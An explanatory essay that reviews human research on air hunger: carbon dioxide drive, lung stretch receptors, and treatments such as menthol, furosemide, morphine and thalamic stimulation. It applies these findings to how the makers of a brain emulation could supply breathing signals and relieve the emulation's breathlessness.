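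If carbon dioxide is held at a steady, normal value, the forebrain sensors probably would not make most emulations panic. An emulation of someone with panic disorder, however, might panic at values that are normal for other people. Lowering the value might not help, because *Breathwork Interventions for Adults with Clinically Diagnosed Anxiety Disorders* notes that deliberate hyperventilation, which lowers carbon dioxide, can also trigger panic in these patients. A supervised challenge test before the scan would show how strongly the person reacts to changes in carbon dioxide.

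Deleting the amygdala would not be a safe solution. All three women without a working amygdala panicked, and the University of Iowa team suggested that an intact one may normally inhibit panic. Electrical stimulation supports the idea that the amygdala can calm breathing. *Forebrain control of breathing* reports that stimulating it for more than 30 seconds stopped patients' breathing without signs of discomfort, although they felt breathless when they voluntarily held their breath for more than 20 seconds.

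Deletion would also change the person, who might no longer recognise outside dangers, and it could hide distress from the makers. Both twins were slow to notice changes in their heartbeat and breathing, and one felt anxious while reporting no breathlessness. An emulation with the same damage might say its breathing felt fine while it was afraid, so the makers would need to ask about fear and breathlessness separately.

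## Supplying lung inflation

The carbon dioxide value affects the strength of an emulation's drive to breathe. The emulation may also need signals that air has arrived, which in people come mainly from the expanding lungs. Doubling the size of each breath can end moderate or severe air hunger even when blood gases stay the same.

### The second breath-hold

In 1954, Fowler asked eight people to hold their breath as long as they could, then take eight breaths of gas containing 8 percent oxygen and 7.5 percent carbon dioxide. This mixture made their blood gases worse, yet they could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds. After eight more breaths of it, they did so again. Parkes reports that in three of the volunteers, end-tidal carbon dioxide averaged 47, 51 and 52 mmHg at the end of the three breath-holds. Their blood oxygen saturation was about 3, 10 and 12 percent below normal.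 If people gave up at a fixed level of carbon dioxide or oxygen, the second and third breath-holds should have been impossible.

Flume and colleagues confirmed the result in 1994 with 24 people, who rated their discomfort continuously. *Air hunger* reproduces one person's recording. In it, discomfort grew throughout the first breath-hold and fell quickly, but not instantly, during five breaths of a similar gas, even though carbon dioxide was rising and oxygen was falling. Physiology News reports that the first breath after a breath-hold brings relief even if it contains only nitrogen and carbon dioxide.

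The ability to hold one's breath again is weaker evidence about the lungs than it appears. According to Parkes, people can also do it after merely trying to inhale against a closed airway, which hardly changes lung volume. They can even do it after a double lung transplant, which cuts the nerves from the lungs. Stopping the voluntary effort may be enough to make another breath-hold possible, perhaps because the diaphragm relaxes. The continuous ratings are more informative because they measure the discomfort itself, but they still combine the effect of inflation with the effect of stopping the effort. Ventilator experiments avoid this problem because the volunteers are not holding their breath.

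### Which nerves carry the relief?

Larger breaths normally remove more carbon dioxide, so to study inflation alone, experimenters add carbon dioxide to the gas as they enlarge the breaths, which keeps the end-tidal level constant. *Air hunger* compares three studies that did this. In one, 12 volunteers breathed 14 times a minute from a bag that limited them first to 10 litres a minute and then to 20, so each breath grew from about 0.7 to 1.4 litres. The other two used mechanical ventilators. All three found similar and very large reductions in air hunger.

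A larger breath stretches the lungs, but it also moves the ribs and diaphragm. In 1992, Manning and colleagues separated the signals from these sources by studying five people with high tetraplegia who could hardly breathe for themselves and had no sensation from the chest wall. A ventilator supplied oxygen-rich gas at a constant rate, and the experimenters held carbon dioxide at a constant, raised level. They switched each person's tidal volume between its usual size and a smaller one, and asked for a rating of air hunger every 30 to 40 seconds.

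In four of the five people, smaller breaths caused much more air hunger. The feeling was almost identical to the one extra carbon dioxide had given them. Signals from the chest wall are therefore not necessary for relief. The experiment could not separate signals from the lungs from those of the upper airways, which also sense a passing breath. *Air hunger* cites a 1988 report by Lansing and colleagues in which anaesthetising the airway of one person with tetraplegia made it harder for them to perceive the size of a breath.

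People with transplanted lungs are the opposite case, because they keep sensation from the ribs and diaphragm but lose the nerves from the lungs. In 1996, Harty and colleagues compared five heart-lung transplant recipients with five healthy people. With ventilation fixed, raising carbon dioxide by about 10 mmHg caused strong air hunger in both groups. Roughly doubling the tidal volume relieved it in both groups, though slightly less in the transplant patients.

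Flume and colleagues (1996), in *Relief of the Air Hunger of Breathholding*, added a comparison group of people who had received a new heart but kept their own lungs. Both the lung recipients and the heart recipients became distressed sooner than healthy people and held their breath for less time, so something other than the lung nerves must have shortened their breath-holds. But when they breathed again, discomfort fell more slowly and by less in the lung recipients than in the other two groups.

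*Air hunger* concludes that receptors in the lungs provide most of the relief, because larger breaths helped people with tetraplegia more than they helped people with transplanted lungs. This is probably right, but the transplant patients' remaining relief could have come from the chest wall, the upper airways, or the new lungs, since later work found that some of the nerve supply to transplanted lungs grows back. If some of it came from the new lungs, the experiments overestimate how much relief the chest wall can provide alone.

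Given these results, the vagal signals from the lungs are the first ones to supply to an emulation. Chest wall signals might add some relief, but they enter the nervous system through the spinal cord, so a scan of the brain alone would lack part of their normal route. Four of Manning's five volunteers felt relief without chest wall signals, but the fifth did not, so lung signals might not work for everyone.

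### How quickly does relief arrive?

In Harty's experiment, everyone felt some relief within two seconds of ending a breath-hold, when little fresh blood from the lungs would have reached the brain. The transplant patients did not differ significantly from the healthy people, which suggests that this early relief does not depend on the lung nerves. It may come partly from ending the effort of holding the breath.

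On a ventilator, relief takes longer. *Air hunger* describes a study whose volunteers knew that if they called the sensation intolerable, the experimenters would ease it within two to five breaths. That is roughly 10 to 25 seconds at the 12 to 14 breaths a minute common in this research. This fits Evans and colleagues' finding that ratings changed gradually after abrupt changes in tidal volume.

In the same team's imaging experiment, *BOLD fMRI identifies limbic, paralimbic, and cerebellar activation during air hunger* (2002), just 42 seconds of breaths averaging 0.75 litres caused moderate to severe air hunger at a carbon dioxide level of 41 mmHg. The volunteers described it as "like breath-hold" and "starved for air". Breaths averaging 1.47 litres consistently relieved it.

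The researchers then lowered carbon dioxide to 33 mmHg and repeated the changes in breath size. The small breaths no longer caused air hunger. This fits the subtraction model but does not rule out the mismatch model, because even the small breaths were probably larger than what the brainstem was commanding.

An emulation could therefore probably miss one simulated breath without much discomfort. If the lung program stalled for 40 seconds while the carbon dioxide value was normal, the discomfort might be severe. These times are as the emulation experiences them. If it ran ten times faster than a living brain, a stall of four seconds in laboratory time would feel like 40 seconds to it.

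### Does the person have to control the breath?

To test whether people get more relief when they control their own breaths, Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues trained four paralysed, ventilator-dependent people to enlarge their breaths with a mouth-operated switch. When the experimenters raised carbon dioxide, all four used the switch to take larger breaths, and their air hunger eased. Relief was similar when the experimenters later made the same changes themselves.

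Healthy people can also set a ventilator by how they feel. *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996) let six adults do this at a carbon dioxide level of 46 mmHg. When they breathed for themselves, they took in 17 percent more air than had relieved their air hunger on the ventilator. Either people naturally breathe more than comfort requires, or air from a ventilator relieves air hunger better than air they draw in themselves. Either way, signals of muscle contraction do not seem to add relief.

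This makes an emulation simpler to design. At least as far as air hunger is concerned, its simulated breaths would not have to follow its own commands, and its makers could leave out feedback from working muscles. A switch that lets the emulation change its breath size would still be worth including, because it could get relief without waiting for its makers to respond. If it kept choosing larger breaths, that would also signal discomfort to them.

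However, the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the volunteers knew that someone was watching over them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how it would feel to have no control over one's breathing for months.

### What the stretch receptors signal

The relief most likely comes from the slowly adapting pulmonary stretch receptors, which signal both stretch and volume, according to *Physiology of the Respiratory Drive in ICU Patients*. Each receptor fires faster as the airway wall around it stretches. Some are active at the end of an ordinary breath out, while others start only when the lungs are fuller. A larger breath therefore produces a larger total signal, because the active receptors fire faster and more receptors become active.

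The same receptors affect the timing of breathing through the Hering–Breuer reflex. In animals, newborns and children, more stretch receptor activity ends inhalation sooner and prolongs exhalation, and a large, sustained inflation can stop breathing for some time. In awake adults, according to *Short-term effects of positive end-expiratory pressure on breathing pattern*, the reflex appears only with inflations above about 1 litre, but during sleep or light sedation it also occurs with ordinary breaths. Iber, Simon and colleagues (1995), in *The Breuer-Hering reflex in humans. Effects of pulmonary denervation and hypocapnia*, report that exhalation is no longer prolonged when the vagus nerve is blocked.

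Simulated inflation signals could therefore slow or interrupt an emulation's breathing commands, particularly during sleep. Weaker commands would not necessarily mean that the brainstem model has failed. The makers could check by briefly reducing the inflation signal while the carbon dioxide value is low, when smaller breaths are unlikely to cause air hunger.

#### Would a constant stretch signal be enough?

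A constant signal would be easier to supply than a series of breaths, and some evidence suggests it would help. In *Effect of lung volume on breath holding*, volunteers rebreathed a mixture of 8 percent carbon dioxide and 92 percent oxygen until the gas levels in their lungs were stable, then held their breath at different lung volumes. When their lungs were fuller, the diaphragm's involuntary contractions started later and came less often, and holding their breath was less uncomfortable. In 2007, Vovk and Binks relieved air hunger in ventilated volunteers by raising the volume of air left in their lungs after each breath out.

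But people with full lungs still become distressed if they hold their breath for long enough. Some of that distress comes from rising carbon dioxide, which an emulation's makers could prevent. Lung volume also falls during a breath-hold, by 200 to 500 millilitres a minute according to Parkes. Godfrey and colleagues found that three volunteers held their breath just as long when they slowly exhaled, which suggests that the shrinking stretch signal does not add to the distress. A constant signal would therefore be a reasonable backup if the simulated breaths stopped, but there is much better evidence that rhythmic breaths relieve air hunger.

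#### Receptors for airway closure

The lungs have other sensors besides stretch receptors. *Lung afferent activity* reports at least nine kinds in the lungs and airways, and that nobody can yet link any one kind to one pattern of sensation.

In 2024, Stephen Liberles's group at Harvard found vagal neurons in mice that respond when the airways are compressed but not when they stretch. The neurons connect to neuroepithelial bodies, small clusters of cells in the airway lining that detect the compression with a pressure-sensitive channel called PIEZO2. Stimulating either the neurons or the clusters made mice gasp even when their airways were clear. Destroying either eliminated the gasp that airway closure normally causes. The reflex response to lung inflation did not depend on the clusters, so inflation and closure seem to have separate sensors.

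The mouse experiments suggest that an emulation with no lung signals would differ from one with collapsed lungs. The stretch fibres would be quiet in both, but the closure fibres would be active only with collapsed lungs. A programmer could simulate collapsed lungs by accident by connecting a detailed lung model and leaving its starting volume at zero, and the emulation might then gasp repeatedly. A gasp is a reflex, however, and the mouse experiments cannot show whether closure signals feel like air hunger.

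### What an artificial version would have to reproduce

The makers do not need to simulate a lung in detail to supply these signals. They need the right activity in the nerve fibres that the lungs normally drive. The human and animal evidence suggests the following requirements:

- Some stretch receptor activity between breaths, as there is in resting lungs. Complete silence would correspond to less inflation than a living person has even after breathing out.
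- More activity with each breath, and a larger rise for a larger breath. The range from about 0.75 to 1.5 litres matters most, because it covers the change from air hunger to relief in the ventilator experiments.
- A steady rhythm without long gaps. Ventilated volunteers were comfortable at 12 to 14 large breaths a minute, whether or not they controlled them.
- Closure fibres that stay quiet unless the simulated airways are really meant to close.
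- Resting activity in the other kinds of lung sensor, where the makers can estimate it, since their part in sensation is unknown.

The makers could also send the signal of a 1.5-litre breath without changing the carbon dioxide value. Experimenters have to add carbon dioxide to the inhaled gas to separate inflation from gas exchange in this way. If the makers used a simulated lung to set carbon dioxide, they would have to decide whether to include these large breaths in its calculation.

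### A worked example

The published measurements allow a rough estimate of how breath size and carbon dioxide combine. In the subtraction model, the estimate needs a threshold and two slopes:

air hunger (percent of scale) = 11 × (carbon dioxide − threshold) − 70 × (tidal volume − 0.75)

Carbon dioxide is measured in mmHg and tidal volume in litres, at about 13 breaths a minute. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so results below 0 count as 0 and results above 100 count as 100. The formula applies only after conditions have been steady for about a minute.

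The slope of 11 comes from the ten healthy people whom Chapman and colleagues tested at their resting ventilation. The slope of 70 is an estimate from Evans and colleagues' imaging experiment, in which breaths 0.72 litres larger relieved moderate to severe air hunger. If "moderate to severe" means about 50 percent of the scale and the relief was complete, each additional litre removes about 70 points.

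The threshold is harder to choose. Chapman's healthy volunteers first felt air hunger at about 43 mmHg, but Evans's volunteers already had moderate to severe air hunger at 41 mmHg. With a slope of 11, a rating of 50 percent at 41 mmHg implies a threshold of about 36.5 mmHg. This lower threshold also fits the results of Banzett and colleagues, who studied paralysed volunteers. For the 0.92-litre breaths in their published example, it predicts a rating of about 71 percent at 44 mmHg, where they reported severe air hunger, and zero at 35 mmHg, where they reported little or none.

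The table therefore uses both thresholds:

| Condition | Carbon dioxide | Tidal volume | Rating with a 43 mmHg threshold | Rating with a 36.5 mmHg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drive | 40 mmHg | 0.75 litres | 0% | 39% |
| Raised drive | 45 mmHg | 0.75 litres | 22% | 94% |
| Raised drive with larger breaths | 45 mmHg | 1.5 litres | 0% | 41% |

Doubling the size of each breath removes up to 53 points, about as much as lowering carbon dioxide by 5 mmHg. But the 6.5 mmHg gap between the two thresholds corresponds to 72 points, so uncertainty about the threshold matters more than the choice between small and large breaths. Some of the gap may come from differences in people's resting carbon dioxide or in how the experimenters controlled their breathing. *Air hunger* also shows that sensitivity varied widely among 16 healthy people tested the same way.

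Measuring the original person's threshold before the scan would be better than using an average. Laboratories already adjust the stimulus in a similar way. *Inhaled furosemide for relief of air hunger versus sense of breathing effort* chose the carbon dioxide level for its air hunger test by aiming for a rating of 50 percent. If nobody had measured the threshold, 40 mmHg with breaths of 1.5 litres would be a sensible starting point, since the formula predicts no air hunger at those values with either threshold.

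The example extrapolates by combining slopes from different groups of people, turning the words "moderate to severe" into a number, and assuming that a litre of inflation gives the same relief at every carbon dioxide level. The composite graph in *Air hunger* relies on a similar assumption at low ventilation, where its line is hypothetical and passes through a single data point.

The extrapolation is most doubtful for an emulation with no lung signals. With tidal volume set to zero and the higher threshold, the formula gives a rating of 20 percent at 40 mmHg, and air hunger would begin at about 38 mmHg. With the lower threshold, the rating is 91 percent and air hunger would begin at about 32 mmHg. No human data cover this condition at steady state. The smallest breaths in the composite graph are about 0.36 litres, from four people who breathed 5 litres a minute at 14 breaths a minute while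 carbon dioxide rose until they could not tolerate it.

Motionless lungs still contain air and stretch some of the receptors, so a tidal volume of zero would not mean zero lung signal. An emulation that received no signal from its lung nerves might therefore feel air hunger even at carbon dioxide values below 32 mmHg. If its makers had to turn off the lung signals, for example to repair the lung program, it would be safer to lower the carbon dioxide value well below 32 mmHg first, and to restore the breaths before raising the value again.

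## Relieving air hunger without lung signals

If an emulation's lung signals were missing or wrong, its makers could start by lowering the carbon dioxide value. Doctors and physiologists have tried four other ways to relieve breathlessness: moving air on the face, inhaled furosemide, opioids, and electrical stimulation of the thalamus. The people they treated had lungs and, as far as anyone knew, working vagus nerves, so we can only infer how well these methods would work in a brain with no lung signals.

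### Moving air on the face

In 1987, Schwartzstein and colleagues reported that cold on the face reduced breathlessness they had induced in healthy people. Some doctors now give breathless patients a small handheld fan. Swan and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2019 and concluded that moving air relieves chronic breathlessness in people with advanced disease. *Fentanyl or morphine for persistent dyspnoea in COPD* (van Dijk, Mooren and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for the handheld fan as moderate.

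People can feel whether a fan is blowing on them, so some of the relief could come from expecting it to help. A trial listed by Veeva, a clinical trials database, deals with this partly by blowing air at the leg as a placebo while patients cycle.

Signals from the face, nose and mouth travel through the trigeminal nerve to the brainstem, and from there to the thalamus and the part of the cortex that handles touch. Animal experiments suggest that signals from the lining of the nose also reach the nucleus of the solitary tract, where the lung signals enter the brain. Facial airflow might therefore act on some of the same cells as a breath, but nobody has shown that the relief arises in those cells.

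Menthol stimulates cold receptors in the nose and throat. *Sensory properties of menthol and smoking topography* cites four studies in which people felt more air passing through the nose after taking menthol, although nothing physical had changed. *Herbal medicine approach to relieving dyspnea* describes an early experiment in which healthy people breathed against a load. Inhaling menthol reduced their discomfort without changing their breathing. A strawberry scent had no effect, so a pleasant smell was not enough.

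The European Lung Foundation's *Can menthol inhalation reduce the feeling of breathlessness?* (2026) summarises a larger study. Thirty healthy adults breathed against a resistance in four short sessions, inhaling menthol in two and a strawberry scent in the other two. With menthol, they rated their breathlessness as less intense and less unpleasant and reported less air hunger. Their breathing pattern did not change meaningfully. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a smaller brain response to signals from breathing, which suggests that menthol changed how the brain processed those signals.

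Breathing against a resistance mainly causes a sense of effort, so the study is a weak test of air hunger. Strawberry also does not feel cold, so participants could probably tell the sessions apart.

The effect seems to extend to patients. Schaeffer (2025), in *Does Menthol Inhalation Alleviate Exertional Dyspnea in COPD?*, tested 20 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. They reported less air hunger during exercise when they inhaled menthol through a sealed mask than with a placebo. Chewing menthol gum before walking was less reliable. Prieur, Beaumont and Delorme (2021), in *Short-term effects of menthol on walking dyspnoea in patients with COPD*, found that the gum reduced breathlessness in only a third of patients, though two-thirds felt less discomfort.

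Menthol is usually thought to relieve breathlessness by making the brain register more airflow than there is. *Dyspnea Reduction With L‐Menthol Inhalation Improves High‐Intensity Endurance Running Performance* notes that most of the evidence for this comes from people at rest who were not breathless. The paper identifies only two studies that measured both perceived airflow and relief from breathlessness.

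This would be the easiest method to try in an emulation. The makers could add activity to the trigeminal fibres that respond to cold without changing the brain model, and time it to match each simulated breath in, as happens when air cools the nose. But the human studies give no reason to expect this to replace a full set of lung signals, because the participants' lungs were still inflating and menthol or a fan added to the relief they were already getting.

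### Making the lung receptors more sensitive

Doctors normally use furosemide to remove excess fluid from the body. In rats, it also makes the lungs' inflation receptors more sensitive. Moosavi, Binks and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of inhaled furosemide on air hunger induced in healthy humans*, combined this with the finding that lung inflation relieves air hunger. If inhaled furosemide makes each breath produce a larger signal, the brain should respond as though the breath were larger.

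The best result in healthy people comes from the furosemide experiment in the previous section. The drug reduced air hunger more than inhaled salt water did, by about 10 percent of the scale, but it did not reduce the sense of work and effort. The theory predicts this, since the stretch receptors seem to relieve air hunger in particular.

The relief was small. In the earlier worked example, each extra litre of tidal volume reduced air hunger by about 70 points, so a breath about 0.14 litres larger would give the same 10-point reduction. A programmer could produce that reduction directly by increasing the simulated stretch signal.

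Other results are less encouraging. *Controlled Delivery of 80 mg Aerosol Furosemide* tested a high dose in 15 patients who became breathless during exercise and found no significant difference from salt water. Four patients improved by at least 20 percent of the scale with furosemide, but two did so with salt water, and one became worse with furosemide. When breathlessness varies from one test to the next, a few patients will probably show large improvements anyway, so these four are weak evidence that the drug works for some people. *Aerosol furosemide for dyspnea*, a 2018 paper that *Air hunger* cites, reports that high-dose controlled delivery does not make the treatment more effective.

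Even if the drug worked well, copying its effect would not help an emulation with no lung signals, because a more sensitive receptor only amplifies a signal that already exists. The method could help if simulated breaths were reaching the receptors but producing too little activity in the vagal fibres, perhaps because the makers had set the receptors' firing rates too low.

### Morphine in the laboratory

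Opioids reduce the brainstem's response to carbon dioxide. *Using Laboratory Models to Test Treatment* (Banzett, Adams and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which six healthy volunteers received intravenous morphine on one day and a placebo on another, in random order and without knowing which was which. The dose was 0.07 milligrams per kilogram, or about 5 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. The researchers restricted the volunteers' ventilation and varied their carbon dioxide. Morphine greatly reduced the volunteers' breathing discomfort and weakened their breathing response to carbon dioxide.

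*Air hunger* contrasts this with a 1990 experiment by Supinski and colleagues, who gave people codeine, another opioid, and had them breathe in against heavy loads. Codeine did not reduce their breathing discomfort, although the dose was strong enough to relieve pain from a cold stimulus. The review treats the contrast as more evidence that air hunger and effort have different mechanisms.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments are hard to compare because they used different drugs, doses and rating scales. Even the heaviest load produced discomfort equivalent only to the word "unpleasant", which left less room for improvement than severe air hunger did. A single experiment that gave the same people the same drug during both tasks would be more convincing.

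It is also unclear where morphine acts. The weaker breathing response suggests that it lowers the drive to breathe, which would leave less demand for the lungs to satisfy. Morphine could also make the remaining signal less unpleasant, as it does with pain. The makers of an emulation would want to know which, because they could lower the drive by reducing the carbon dioxide value, without simulating a drug.

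### Why the large trials found no benefit

The laboratory result led many doctors to expect that morphine would help patients with chronic breathlessness. Some small trials found that it did, but most of the larger ones have found no benefit.

In *Effect of regular low-dose extended-release morphine on chronic breathlessness* (2022), Ekström, Ferreira and colleagues report the BEAMS trial of 156 people with COPD at 20 Australian centres. Patients took 8 or 16 milligrams of slow-release morphine a day, or a placebo. After a week, their worst daily breathlessness, on a scale from 0 to 10, had fallen by 0.8 points with 8 milligrams, 1.0 with 16 milligrams and 0.7 with placebo. After adjustment for differences between the groups, each dose was 0.3 points better than placebo, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a benefit of 1.1 points, and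 the confidence intervals exclude an average benefit that large.

The MABEL trial in the UK lasted longer and included people with other heart and lung conditions. It analysed 140 patients, who took 5 to 10 milligrams of morphine twice a day or a placebo. After 28 days, their worst breathlessness averaged 6.19 with morphine and 6.10 with placebo. There were 15 serious adverse events in the morphine group and three in the placebo group, though the investigators attributed only three of the 15 to the drug.

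van Dijk and colleagues compared morphine, a fentanyl patch and a placebo in 58 people with severe COPD, each of whom was meant to try all three. Neither opioid helped. Breathlessness improved by at least one point in 46 percent of patients during the placebo period, 42 percent during the morphine period and 33 percent during the fentanyl period.

*Should opioids be used for breathlessness and in whom?*, a debate between researchers, describes a larger trial with more positive results. In this trial, MORDYC, 111 people with COPD took morphine or a placebo for four weeks, and those on morphine reported better health overall. According to van Dijk and colleagues, breathlessness did not improve in the whole group, but worst breathlessness improved modestly in the patients most disabled by it. BEAMS recruited only patients with that level of disability and did not find the same benefit.

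There are several possible reasons why the laboratory and clinical results differ:

- **The patients were often comfortable at rest.** Magnus Ekström, who led BEAMS, told Medical Xpress' *New study on morphine treatment in people with COPD* (2022) that most of them were not breathless at rest. The laboratory volunteers had constant air hunger for the drug to relieve.
- **Patients can change how active they are.** Someone who feels better may walk further until they are just as breathless as before. MABEL gives this idea slight support, since patients on morphine did about 9.5 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In BEAMS, morphine did not increase the number of steps patients took.
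- **The ratings depended on memory.** Patients in daily-life trials typically rated the previous 24 hours in an evening diary, whereas the volunteers rated what they were feeling at the time.
- **The drug reached the brain differently.** A single intravenous dose has a strong effect for a short time, while slow-release capsules spread a modest dose over the day. However, van Dijk and colleagues found no consistent pattern of higher doses in the trials that reported a benefit.

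van Dijk and colleagues think the difference in setting matters most. They cite a meta-analysis by Smallwood and colleagues in which opioids reduced breathlessness during laboratory exercise tests but not in daily life. This favours the first two explanations, because an exercise test makes everyone breathless and fixes how hard they work.

A rise in carbon dioxide probably played little part at the doses used in BEAMS and the trial by van Dijk and colleagues. If morphine made patients breathe less, carbon dioxide would build up and restore some of the drive to breathe, but neither trial found a significant increase.

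The trials are the better guide for patients. The Medical Republic's *Morphine underperforms in breathlessness trial* quotes a commentary on MABEL that recommends no longer considering long-acting morphine for chronic breathlessness. But an emulation with a fixed carbon dioxide value and no lung signals could have constant air hunger at rest, and it could not cancel the relief by walking further. Its condition would be closer to that of Banzett's six volunteers, so the failure of the trials is only weak evidence that simulated opioids would not help it.

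The makers would still have reasons to be careful. The laboratory experiment tested only single doses, so it doesn't show whether relief would last for months. Simulated opioids would also affect much more than breathing. In BEAMS, 16 milligrams of morphine increased drowsiness by 1.6 points more than placebo did on a ten-point scale. An emulation without a gut wouldn't get constipated, but it could still become drowsy.

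### Stimulating the thalamus

Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes to deliver constant electrical pulses to a small part of the brain. Surgeons treat severe tremor by placing the electrodes in the ventral intermediate nucleus, a part of the thalamus involved in movement. One patient with this implant also had COPD and became less breathless when the stimulator was on.

*Deep brain stimulation of the motor thalamus relieves experimentally induced air hunger* (Chapman, Divanbeighi Zand and colleagues, 2024) followed this up in 16 people with tremor. The researchers limited each person's ventilation to about its resting level and added carbon dioxide for five minutes, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. End-tidal carbon dioxide averaged 43 mmHg both times. Mean air hunger was 67 percent of the scale with the stimulator off and 52 percent with it on. Thirteen people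 felt less air hunger with stimulation, two felt more and one felt no difference. The changes ranged from a fall of 52.5 points to a rise of 7.5.

#### Could the patients tell?

The researchers randomised the order of the tests, and the order did not affect the amount of relief. But they do not describe any blinding, which would have been hard to achieve because the patients' tremor returned when the stimulator was off. Five other people could not complete the test because their tremor was too severe. One participant said afterwards that the test "felt far easier when my DBS was ON", so this person knew when the stimulator was on.

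A patient who expects the stimulator to help may give lower ratings when it is on. Severe tremor could also make the whole test more unpleasant, which could raise the air hunger rating. Chapman and colleagues found no correlation between how much a person's tremor improved and how much their air hunger eased. This makes tremor a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out expectation, because someone whose tremor improved only slightly could still know that the stimulator was on.

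#### Gate or relay?

The thalamus is a reasonable target for treatment because, in the cat recordings, thalamic neurons began firing strongly once the drive to breathe passed a threshold. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the thalamus acts as a gate, controlling how much of the air hunger signal reaches the cortex. On this account, stimulation reduces how much gets through.

They also describe the stimulation as a "virtual lesion", because pulses at the high frequencies used for tremor disrupt the nucleus's normal activity. The two descriptions could have opposite implications for an emulation. Silencing the nucleus should relieve air hunger if the nucleus relays the signal, but worsen it if the nucleus holds the signal back. In that case, the makers would need to increase its activity instead.

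The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and the relief may have another cause. The pulses could spread to neighbouring sensory areas, but that should cause tingling in the limbs, which the patients did not report. They could also affect a wider network that includes the insula. A direct effect on breathing is less likely, since resting breathing was the same with the stimulator on and off. Chapman and colleagues call their proposed mechanisms highly speculative and note that no brain imaging study of breathlessness had previously implicated this nucleus.

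An emulation would allow a better experiment. Its makers could change the activity of the nucleus without telling the emulation, record the signal on both sides of the thalamus, and undo the change within moments. They could also disconnect the nucleus from the simulated muscles, so that a returning tremor would not reveal the experimental condition. Until someone had run this experiment, altering the thalamus would be a poor choice for routine use, particularly because the same nucleus helps control movement.

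### What each method would require in an emulation

Facial airflow is the easiest method to reverse because it adds an input and leaves the copied brain unchanged. The other methods change a receptor or a circuit.

| Method | Change to the emulation | Would it work with no lung signals? | Best evidence in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial airflow or menthol | An added input: more activity in the cold-sensitive fibres of the trigeminal nerve | Possibly | Menthol reduced air hunger in 30 healthy adults without changing their breathing |
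| Furosemide | A changed receptor: more vagal activity for each simulated breath | No, because there is nothing to amplify | About 10 points of relief in healthy adults, but no significant benefit in 15 patients |
| Opioids | Changed receptors inside the brain, with effects on many circuits | Probably, if they lower the drive | A large reduction in six volunteers, but little or no benefit in the large trials |
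| Thalamic stimulation | A changed circuit between the brainstem and the cortex | Possibly | About 14 points of relief in 16 people, apparently without blinding |

Chapman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which healthy people's air hunger rose by 6.7 percent of the scale for each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide, and the worked example used a slope of 11. By these figures, lowering the carbon dioxide value by 1.3 to 2.1 mmHg would relieve air hunger about as much as stimulating the thalamus, and lowering it by 0.9 to 1.4 mmHg would match furosemide. These comparisons are rough because the slopes come from people with working lungs, but they suggest that the makers should rarely need to alter the thalamus or the lung receptors to get this much relief.

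The other methods would matter more if the carbon dioxide value were already low and the emulation still felt short of air. Facial airflow would be the sensible one to try first. If it failed, the makers could briefly test simulated opioids, but they should expect side effects. They should also look for something other than carbon dioxide that is increasing the drive to breathe, because correcting that source would be better than any of these treatments.

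### Could relief hide a fault?

Air hunger is an alarm, so relieving it without correcting the cause can be dangerous. For a mild example, *Sensory properties of menthol and smoking topography* cites one study in which a menthol lozenge helped people hold their breath longer, although it supplied no extra oxygen.

*Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure* describes a trial in more serious cases, in which doctors gave morphine or a placebo to 22 intensive care patients who were severely short of breath. Four hours after the initial doses, median breathlessness was 18 on a 100-point scale with morphine and 50 with placebo. However, average breathlessness over 24 hours did not differ between the groups, and patients given morphine were more likely to need a breathing tube.

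The trial was small, and the difference in the use of breathing tubes was only just significant. The trial also cannot show whether any harm came from morphine hiding a warning or from morphine weakening the patients' breathing. Only the first would support the objection to silencing an alarm, but either would be a good reason to treat the cause of breathlessness as well as the feeling.

Air hunger in an emulation may not indicate any real danger. The emulation's neurons do not need oxygen, and its carbon dioxide level is a number in a program. If a high value has no other harmful effects, the emulation could feel as though it were suffocating for years without physical harm. The feeling would then serve no protective purpose, and leaving it in place would only prolong the distress.

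This reply is right about suffocation, but air hunger could still be the first sign that the lung program had stalled, the chemoreceptors were too sensitive, or the carbon dioxide value had drifted. The makers could detect a stalled program or a drifting value automatically, but an oversensitive chemoreceptor would be harder to detect because all the inputs would look normal. The danger might also be partly real in some virtual bodies, for example if low simulated oxygen slowed the emulated neurons.

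The makers of an emulation should therefore relieve its air hunger before looking for the cause, unlike the usual order in medicine. A doctor who relieves breathlessness before finding its cause may lose time that the patient needs. The makers could preserve the evidence by saving the emulation's current state and a full record of its signals, then relieve the air hunger at once and look for the fault in the record afterwards.

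Where the relief acts also matters. Lowering the carbon dioxide value reduces both the drive and the feeling, so the phrenic commands would remain a useful check on what the emulation says. A change in the thalamus might reduce the feeling while the drive stayed high. The makers would then see strong breathing commands from an emulation that said it was comfortable, and could not easily tell whether the treatment had worked or had only made the emulation less able to notice or report its distress. If they had to use such a treatment, they should occasionally withdraw it for a short time, with the emulation's agreement, to check whether the original problem remained.

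## Replacing vagus nerve signals

The makers of an emulation would have to choose a signal, or silence, for every vagal fibre that once came from the lungs, heart and gut. Evidence from humans covers both missing and artificial signals. Surgeons have cut vagal branches to treat ulcers, physiologists have anaesthetised the nerve in awake volunteers, and doctors have implanted devices that send electrical pulses along it.

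### Cutting the nerve below the diaphragm

Before better ulcer treatments existed, surgeons often cut the vagus nerve to reduce stomach acid, an operation called vagotomy. *Gut-to-Brain α-Synuclein Transmission in Parkinson’s Disease* distinguishes three types. Truncal vagotomy cuts the whole nerve, selective vagotomy cuts only the branches to the stomach, and superselective (or highly selective) vagotomy cuts only those to the stomach's upper and middle parts. Even truncal vagotomy is done around the lower oesophagus, so it disconnects the abdominal organs but leaves the fibres from the lungs and heart intact. Vagotomy patients therefore provide evidence about missing gut signals but almost none about air hunger.

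The patients noticed mostly digestive effects. Tanner's *The Care of Peptic Ulcer Patients* followed up 192 truncal vagotomies after 11 to 21 years and graded more than 90 percent of the results as satisfactory. Depending on sex and the type of operation, 21 to 29 percent of patients had mild bouts of diarrhoea and up to 5 percent had serious ones. The grades were meant to compare ulcer operations and would probably have missed a subtle change in mood.

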